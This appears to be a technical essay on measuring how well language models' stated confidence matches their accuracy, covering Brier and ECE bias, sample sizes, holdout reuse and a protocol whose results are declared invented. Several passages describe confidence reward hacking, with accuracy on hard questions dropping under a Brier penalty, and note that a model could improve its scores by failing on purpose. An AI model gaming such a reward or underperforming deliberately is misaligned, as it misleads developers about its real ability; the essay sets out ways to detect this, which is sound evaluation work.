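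A model's Brier score should be compared with the score from stating the same confidence for every answer. If accuracy is a, stating a every time scores a(1 − a), and trained confidence should score lower. Models trained with the combined reward of Damani and colleagues don't always beat this baseline. The model trained on mathematics scored 0.28 on unfamiliar datasets, where it was right 50.9% of the time, while stating 0.51 for every answer would have scored 0.25. The model trained on HotpotQA scored 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets, which is better than any single constant would have scored. But someone who knew only the model's accuracy on each dataset, and stated it for every answer there, would have averaged 0.17.

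To check for confidence reward hacking, the developer has to train a second model with a correctness-only reward and compare the two models' accuracy at each level of difficulty. When Tan and colleagues used a Brier penalty of weight 2, accuracy on hard questions fell from 0.21 to 0.10. About 170 hard questions per model are enough to detect a drop that large reliably. Detecting a fall from 0.21 to 0.19 takes about 6,300 per model, or fewer if both models answer the same questions. Measuring the abstention rate also helps, because a model that games the reward may answer "Unknown", but this rate doesn't count made-up wrong answers.

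A developer can check the spread of reported confidence without grading any answers, by counting how many different values the model uses and what share of replies the three most common values cover. A narrow spread is harmless if the questions are equally hard, so it helps to compare an easy set with a hard one. Average confidence should fall from the easy set to the hard one by about as much as accuracy does.

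A test for shift should withhold whole topics, not just individual questions. Yax and colleagues also chose their topics so that accuracy was similar in the training and test parts, which helps avoid mistaking a difference in difficulty for a failure to generalize. A developer can use their distance measure to sort test questions into four groups, from nearest to farthest from the training data, and compute the gap between confidence and accuracy in each. Computing the same gaps for the untrained model shows how much of any trend was already there.

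Questions about events after training test calibration on answers the model can't have memorized. Suppose a model has memorized half of a benchmark and gets half of the rest right. If it states 0.75 for every answer, its ECE on the benchmark is zero, but on new questions of the same kind it is overconfident by 0.25. New questions take time to collect, and ten questions about the same election provide much less evidence about calibration than ten independent ones.

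Errors that a model makes consistently need their own test set because averages over all questions hide them. A developer can build one by sampling the original model 20 times per question and keeping the questions on which at least 18 replies agree. The set should include questions the model gets right as well as ones it gets wrong, because in a set of only errors, accuracy is zero by construction and any confidence above zero looks like overconfidence. AUROC then shows whether the model's confidence is higher on its consistent correct answers than on its consistent errors.

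Another useful check is to compare the trained confidence with a source of confidence that training did not change, such as the share of the original model's samples that agree with the trained model's answer. Both should first go through the same correction curve, fitted to development data. Otherwise, the comparison will mostly reflect the untrained source's lack of correction. If the untrained source's AUROC is as high as the trained confidence's, training has adjusted the level of confidence the model states without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

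### Checks without an answer key

Some checks need no grades because they test whether a model's confidence values fit together. If a question has only one right answer, the probabilities of all the different answers can't add up to more than 1. Damani and colleagues turn this into a test:

- They sample several replies to a question, each with a stated confidence.
- They group replies that give the same answer and average the confidence within each group.
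- They add up these averages. The sum should be at most 1, and exactly 1 if the answers cover every possibility.

If six replies say "Paris" with an average confidence of 0.7 and four say "Lyon" with an average of 0.5, the averages sum to 1.2, so at least one is too high. On HotpotQA, the sums for the model trained with the combined reward clustered tightly around 1. On unfamiliar datasets, the sums for both this model and the one trained only on correctness exceeded 1, but the combined-reward model's stayed much closer to 1.

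A model can pass the HotpotQA test without being calibrated, though Damani and colleagues read the result as a sign of calibration. If the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample with a confidence of 0.95, the sum is 0.95. It also passes if it assigns 0.9 to a wrong answer and 0.1 to the right one, or 0 to every answer. The test therefore detects overconfidence only where the model's answers vary across samples.

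Failing the test also doesn't prove that ECE is high. Suppose that on every question a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time, and always states a confidence of 0.6. Its confidences in the two answers add up to 1.2, which fails the test, but its ECE is zero because 60% of its replies are right.

Damani and colleagues also sampled several written analyses of the same answer, each ending in a confidence value. The values usually differed little, and averaging them improved the Brier score only modestly. This shows that the model's confidence is stable, but a model can also be consistently confident in a wrong answer.

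A check that uses only a model's answers and confidence values cannot certify calibration on a new subject without further assumptions. The same answers and confidence values could come with an answer key that makes the model mostly right or one that makes it mostly wrong, and the check would give the same result in both cases. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves the corresponding result for accuracy, which cannot be estimated from unlabeled data without assumptions about the distribution shift.

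Estimating accuracy requires an assumption, and the estimate depends on which one is chosen. Suppose a model answers half of familiar questions correctly. It states only two confidence values, 0.8 and 0.2, uses them equally often, and is calibrated at both. On a new subject, it states 0.8 for only 32% of its answers. One could assume that accuracy at each confidence value has stayed the same. One could instead assume label shift, in which the share of correct answers changes but the distribution of confidence within correct answers and within incorrect answers stays the same.

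| | Familiar subject | New subject, same accuracy at each value | New subject, label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers at 0.8 | 50% | 32% | 32% |
| Accuracy at 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy at 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Overall accuracy | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| ECE | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The last two columns fit the ungraded replies equally well. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) gives a method for the label-shift case that reweights graded answers from the familiar subject. Its estimate approaches the true calibration error as the data grow if the change is a label shift, but only graded answers from the new subject can show whether it is.

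### How many graded answers a check needs

Suppose a model states a confidence c and the true accuracy at that confidence is a. To detect the difference with 80% probability, using a two-sided test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, a developer needs about

n = [(1.96 √(c(1 − c)) + 0.84 √(a(1 − a))) / (c − a)]²

independent answers.

| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|
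| 90% | 70% | 24 |
| 90% | 80% | 85 |
| 90% | 85% | 315 |
| 90% | 88% | 1,850 |

Serious overconfidence can therefore be detected with relatively few graded answers, while a claim of near-perfect calibration takes thousands to support. These counts are for a single confidence level. If a model states 90% for only one answer in ten, the check in the second row requires 850 graded answers in total, and the check in the last row requires 18,500.

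Testing many confidence levels also produces false alarms. If each of ten levels is tested at a 5% false-alarm rate, a perfectly calibrated model fails at least one test 40% of the time. Lowering the rate to 0.5% per level reduces that chance to about 5%, but raises the number of answers needed from 85 to about 140.

Replies to the same question aren't independent, because a model that gets a question wrong once will often get it wrong again. Tan and colleagues graded 16 replies per question in most of their tests. If the correlation between the outcomes of two replies to a question is 0.5, those 16 replies carry about as much information as two independent ones. Interval estimates should therefore be computed by resampling whole questions, with all their replies, rather than single replies.

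The precision of an AUROC estimate is limited by the number of examples of the rarer outcome. If a model with 95% accuracy gives 200 answers, only ten are wrong, and an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of roughly 0.08. That is too imprecise to distinguish fairly informative confidence scores from nearly useless ones.

### Why binned ECE is biased

ECE errs in two directions. In small samples it tends to be too high, because chance moves each bin's accuracy away from its true value and ECE counts every gap as positive. For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidence values all lie near 0.7, sorted into ten bins of equal size, the expected ECE is:

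| Graded answers | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model |
|---|---|
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 |
| 20,000 | 0.01 |

*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) showed that estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) are biased on small samples, using a million simulated samples of 200 answers each from a perfectly calibrated image classifier. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, which confidence training aims to produce. A reported fall in ECE from 0.05 to 0.03 may therefore mean little if the test set is small.

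Coarse bins can understate calibration error because overconfident and underconfident answers in the same bin cancel out. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) construct an extreme case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. For a real image classifier, the usual 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice as high.

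For the upward bias, Kumar and colleagues recommend a correction from meteorology, which subtracts the part of each squared gap that chance alone would produce:

corrected squared error = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × [(accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ)² − accuracyₘ(1 − accuracyₘ)/(nₘ − 1)]

Suppose 20 answers have a confidence of 0.7 and 12 of them are right. The squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.010, but chance accounts for 0.6 × 0.4/19 = 0.013, so this bin gives no evidence of miscalibration. Kumar and colleagues prove that the estimator that subtracts this chance term needs a sample that grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than linearly. *T-Cal* (2022) shows that the correction also matters when testing for miscalibration, because the uncorrected statistic can be lower for a miscalibrated model than for a calibrated one.

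Roelofs and colleagues suggest a method called ECE-sweep, which puts equal numbers of answers in each bin and keeps adding bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. They tested it by choosing among three correction methods for each of ten image classifiers. Choosing by standard ECE found the best method for three classifiers, and choosing by ECE-sweep found it for seven. Researchers still use ECE-sweep for language models, for example in *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026).

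ECE-sweep is risky for models trained on their own confidence because it assumes that accuracy rises with confidence, and training may have broken that relation. If the more confident half of the answers is less accurate than the other half, the method stops at one bin and reports only the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy, which can be zero even though the model is miscalibrated.

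Stated confidence also clusters on a few values, a problem that image classifiers don't have. According to *Rescaling confidence* (2026), most replies use only two or three values, such as 95 and 100, so a small change in the bins can move a large group of answers. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, going from 10 to 20 bins changed ECE by about 13%. Bins with equal numbers of answers don't fully solve this. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses them with a rule that gives 11 bins for 1,000 answers, but if 600 of those answers share one value, they have to be split arbitrarily among several bins, and each split adds noise. Giving every common value its own bin is simpler. Errors at different confidence values then can't cancel, and only the upward bias remains to be corrected.

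Two estimators from 2026 do without bins. *V-ECE* (2026) fits a curve from confidence to accuracy. For ordinary ECE, the curve only has to be on the correct side of the stated confidence, so it can be wrong about the size of the error as long as it gets the direction right. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sort the answers by confidence and multiply the errors of neighbors:

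rankECE = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − cᵢ)(zᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ₊₁)

In a calibrated model, neighboring errors are unrelated and their products average to zero. If the model is overconfident by 0.2 in some range, neighbors there tend to err in the same direction, and the average product is 0.04. The expected value of this average never exceeds the true squared calibration error, and is close to it unless the error varies erratically with confidence.

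Chatterjee and Barber also explain why some such condition is unavoidable. If confidence can take any value in an interval around 0.5, then for any estimator of the squared error and any sample size, there is some distribution of answers for which the estimate is off by at least 0.125 on average. This is because, when each answer has its own confidence value, a single outcome can't show whether the answer had an even chance of being right or was certain to be right or wrong. The limit doesn't apply to a model that states whole percentages, because many answers share each value.

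The rankECE test for perfect calibration requires no assumptions about the error, but it isn't very sensitive. With 1,000 answers near a confidence of 0.7, the version that is valid for any sample size rejects calibration only if rankECE is above 0.028, which corresponds to a uniform gap of 0.17 between confidence and accuracy. Comparing average confidence with accuracy would usually detect a uniform gap of 0.04 in the same data, but it would miss errors in opposite directions that cancel out, so it makes sense to run both.

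With so many estimators, a developer could report whichever looks best. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECE with equal-width bins, with equal-size bins and in a smoothed form, and gives 95% intervals for the smoothed form from 1,000 resamplings of the data. It warns that these intervals need not contain the estimate itself. Resampling adds more chance variation, which raises ECE and can put the whole interval above the estimate.

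### When a check becomes a target

A held-out set gives a fair estimate only if it had no influence on the model. Developers often use one to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model from some point in training), a prompt or a temperature, and the optimizer's curse makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true Brier score of 0.20, and the held-out set measures each with an independent standard error of 0.01. The best-looking one will score about 0.18. In practice the effect is smaller because checkpoints from one run share many of their errors. Fitting a single temperature to 1,000 answers also biases the estimate only slightly, but repeated rounds of adjusting and retesting bias it more.

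*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a holdout can inflate measured accuracy. The experiment used 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. Half the cases served as the holdout. A simulated analyst chose 500 attributes that seemed to predict the label in both halves and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy on the same holdout was over 63%.

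Their remedy, Thresholdout, puts an algorithm between the analyst and the holdout. The analyst submits a quantity to average, such as the squared error of the confidence, and the algorithm

1. computes the average on both the training data and the holdout;
2. returns the training value if the two differ by less than a slightly randomized threshold;
3. otherwise returns the holdout value with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget;
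4. stops answering when the budget runs out.

As long as the training and holdout values agree, the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout and so can't overfit to it. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout gave a valid estimate of accuracy.

The guarantee requires a very large holdout set. Suppose a developer wants 100 answers that are all within 0.05 of the truth with 95% probability and allows for ten cases of overfitting. The formula of Dwork and colleagues then requires about 55 million holdout examples, compared with about 1,700 if the developer had fixed the 100 quantities in advance. Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical settings aren't meant for direct use, and looser settings worked with 10,000 examples in their experiment. But a developer who uses looser settings is relying on experience rather than the theorem, and answers may be off by as much as the threshold,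 which was 0.04 in that experiment. Many of the differences in ECE that developers want to measure are no larger than that.

Thresholdout also works only for metrics that average a score computed separately on each example. Accuracy and the Brier score fit this description, but ECE and AUROC don't. For these, developers can use SparseValidate, a second method by Dwork and colleagues. It can test any yes-or-no condition on the holdout, such as whether ECE exceeds 0.05, until a set number of tests have returned yes. Most developers will find it simpler to keep several sealed test sets and open each one only once.

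A developer can go further and train on the check itself. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many faults of language models only show when one compares several replies, and that developers should train models for self-consistency across them. They propose to maximize

(ordinary training objective) + λ × (average consistency of related replies),

where consistency is 0 if the replies fit together and −1 if they don't, and λ sets its weight. The fit between a model's confidence and its own behavior is one of their applications, and the rule that confidence in rival answers must not exceed 1 has the same form.

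Pres and colleagues keep the ordinary training objective, which uses correct data or external rewards, because a model can be consistent in trivial ways. If it were trained only on confidence sums, it could state 0 for everything or always give the same answer. They also cite an experiment in which consistency training made models more inclined to agree with the user. Their proposal may well produce more coherent confidence, but a developer who trains on confidence sums can no longer use them as independent evidence of calibration.

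### Should every benchmark report calibration?

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose that every benchmark report a calibration score next to its main score, that leaderboards add a column for it, and that reviewers treat its absence like missing training settings. Their main argument is that this would take little extra work, because the usual measures need only a confidence level for each answer and a judgment of whether it is correct, and most current benchmarks can supply both. They add that miscalibration distorts research as well as practical use. For instance, if a model that generates training data is confident in its errors, the next model learns those errors.

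They concede that when a question has many acceptable answers, such as a request for a summary, researchers haven't agreed on what counts as correct or what the confidence refers to. They suggest working on this while reporting calibration where it is already well defined. They also acknowledge that stated confidence depends on the wording of the prompt. No standard wording exists yet, so two developers could report different values for the same model.

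The more serious objection is that developers would optimize for a leaderboard column. A developer could get a good ECE by having the model state its average accuracy every time. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense prefer the Brier score for this reason, but it also rewards accuracy, so a strong model with uninformative confidence can beat a weaker one with informative confidence. A model can also improve both its ECE and its Brier score by failing on purpose. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because inflating all confidence values leaves it unchanged, but it is the measure that shows whether confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A single number would be easier to manipulate than accuracy, ECE, Brier score and AUROC reported together.

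Standard reporting would also reveal little about rare events. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that automated systems can take actions they consider very unlikely, and that the usual measures don't capture this. To show with 95% confidence that something happens less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester needs about 3,000 cases in which it never happens. Still, reporting an imperfect figure along with the method used would be more useful than reporting none.

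### A protocol for one trained model

Suppose a developer wants to train an 8-billion-parameter model on factual questions with the combined reward of correctness and Brier score. For simplicity, the model states only 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9 as its confidence.

1. Before training, the developer sets aside several whole topics and divides the remaining questions into training, development and final test sets. The developer also writes down which measures to report and what results would count as failure.
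2. A second model gets the same training with a correctness-only reward.
3. The developer uses only the development set to choose the checkpoint and the prompt.
4. People regrade 300 replies from the development set to check the automatic grader, including replies with high confidence that the grader accepted.
5. The developer runs each final test once, with one reply per question, and adds 400 questions about events after training.
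6. The original model answers each question 20 times. Its agreement serves as the untrained source of confidence and picks out the consistent answers.

These results are invented. The figures in parentheses are the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have by chance alone and the Brier score a model would get by giving every answer the same confidence.

| Test | Answers | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
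|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar topics | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.01 (0.01) | 0.17 (0.22) | 0.77 |
| Withheld topics | 2,000 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.12 (0.01) | 0.23 (0.25) | 0.70 |
| Consistent answers on withheld topics | 600 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.13 (0.02) | 0.21 (0.20) | 0.59 |
| Events after training | 400 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.08 (0.03) | 0.22 (0.25) | 0.69 |

On familiar topics, the data are consistent with perfect calibration, and the confidence is informative. On withheld topics, accuracy fell by 13 points but average confidence fell by only one or two. The third row is the most worrying because, when the original model's answers are consistent, the trained confidence does slightly worse than a constant. Users therefore get almost no warning of errors the model makes consistently.

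The developer still has to rule out hacking. On the hardest third of the familiar questions, the model answers 41% correctly and the correctness-only model answers 43%. With about 670 questions in that group, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the true loss in accuracy could also be as high as seven points. If a loss of that size matters, the developer needs more hard questions to rule it out.

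Finally, suppose the original model's agreement across repeated samples has an AUROC of 0.70 on withheld topics, the same as the trained confidence. Then the trained confidence is no better than repeated sampling at separating right answers from wrong ones on unfamiliar topics. The developer could release the confidence only for familiar topics, or collect a few hundred graded answers on each new topic and fit a correction. But if the developer changes the model in response to the table, these questions are no longer held out, and the next version will need a new final test.
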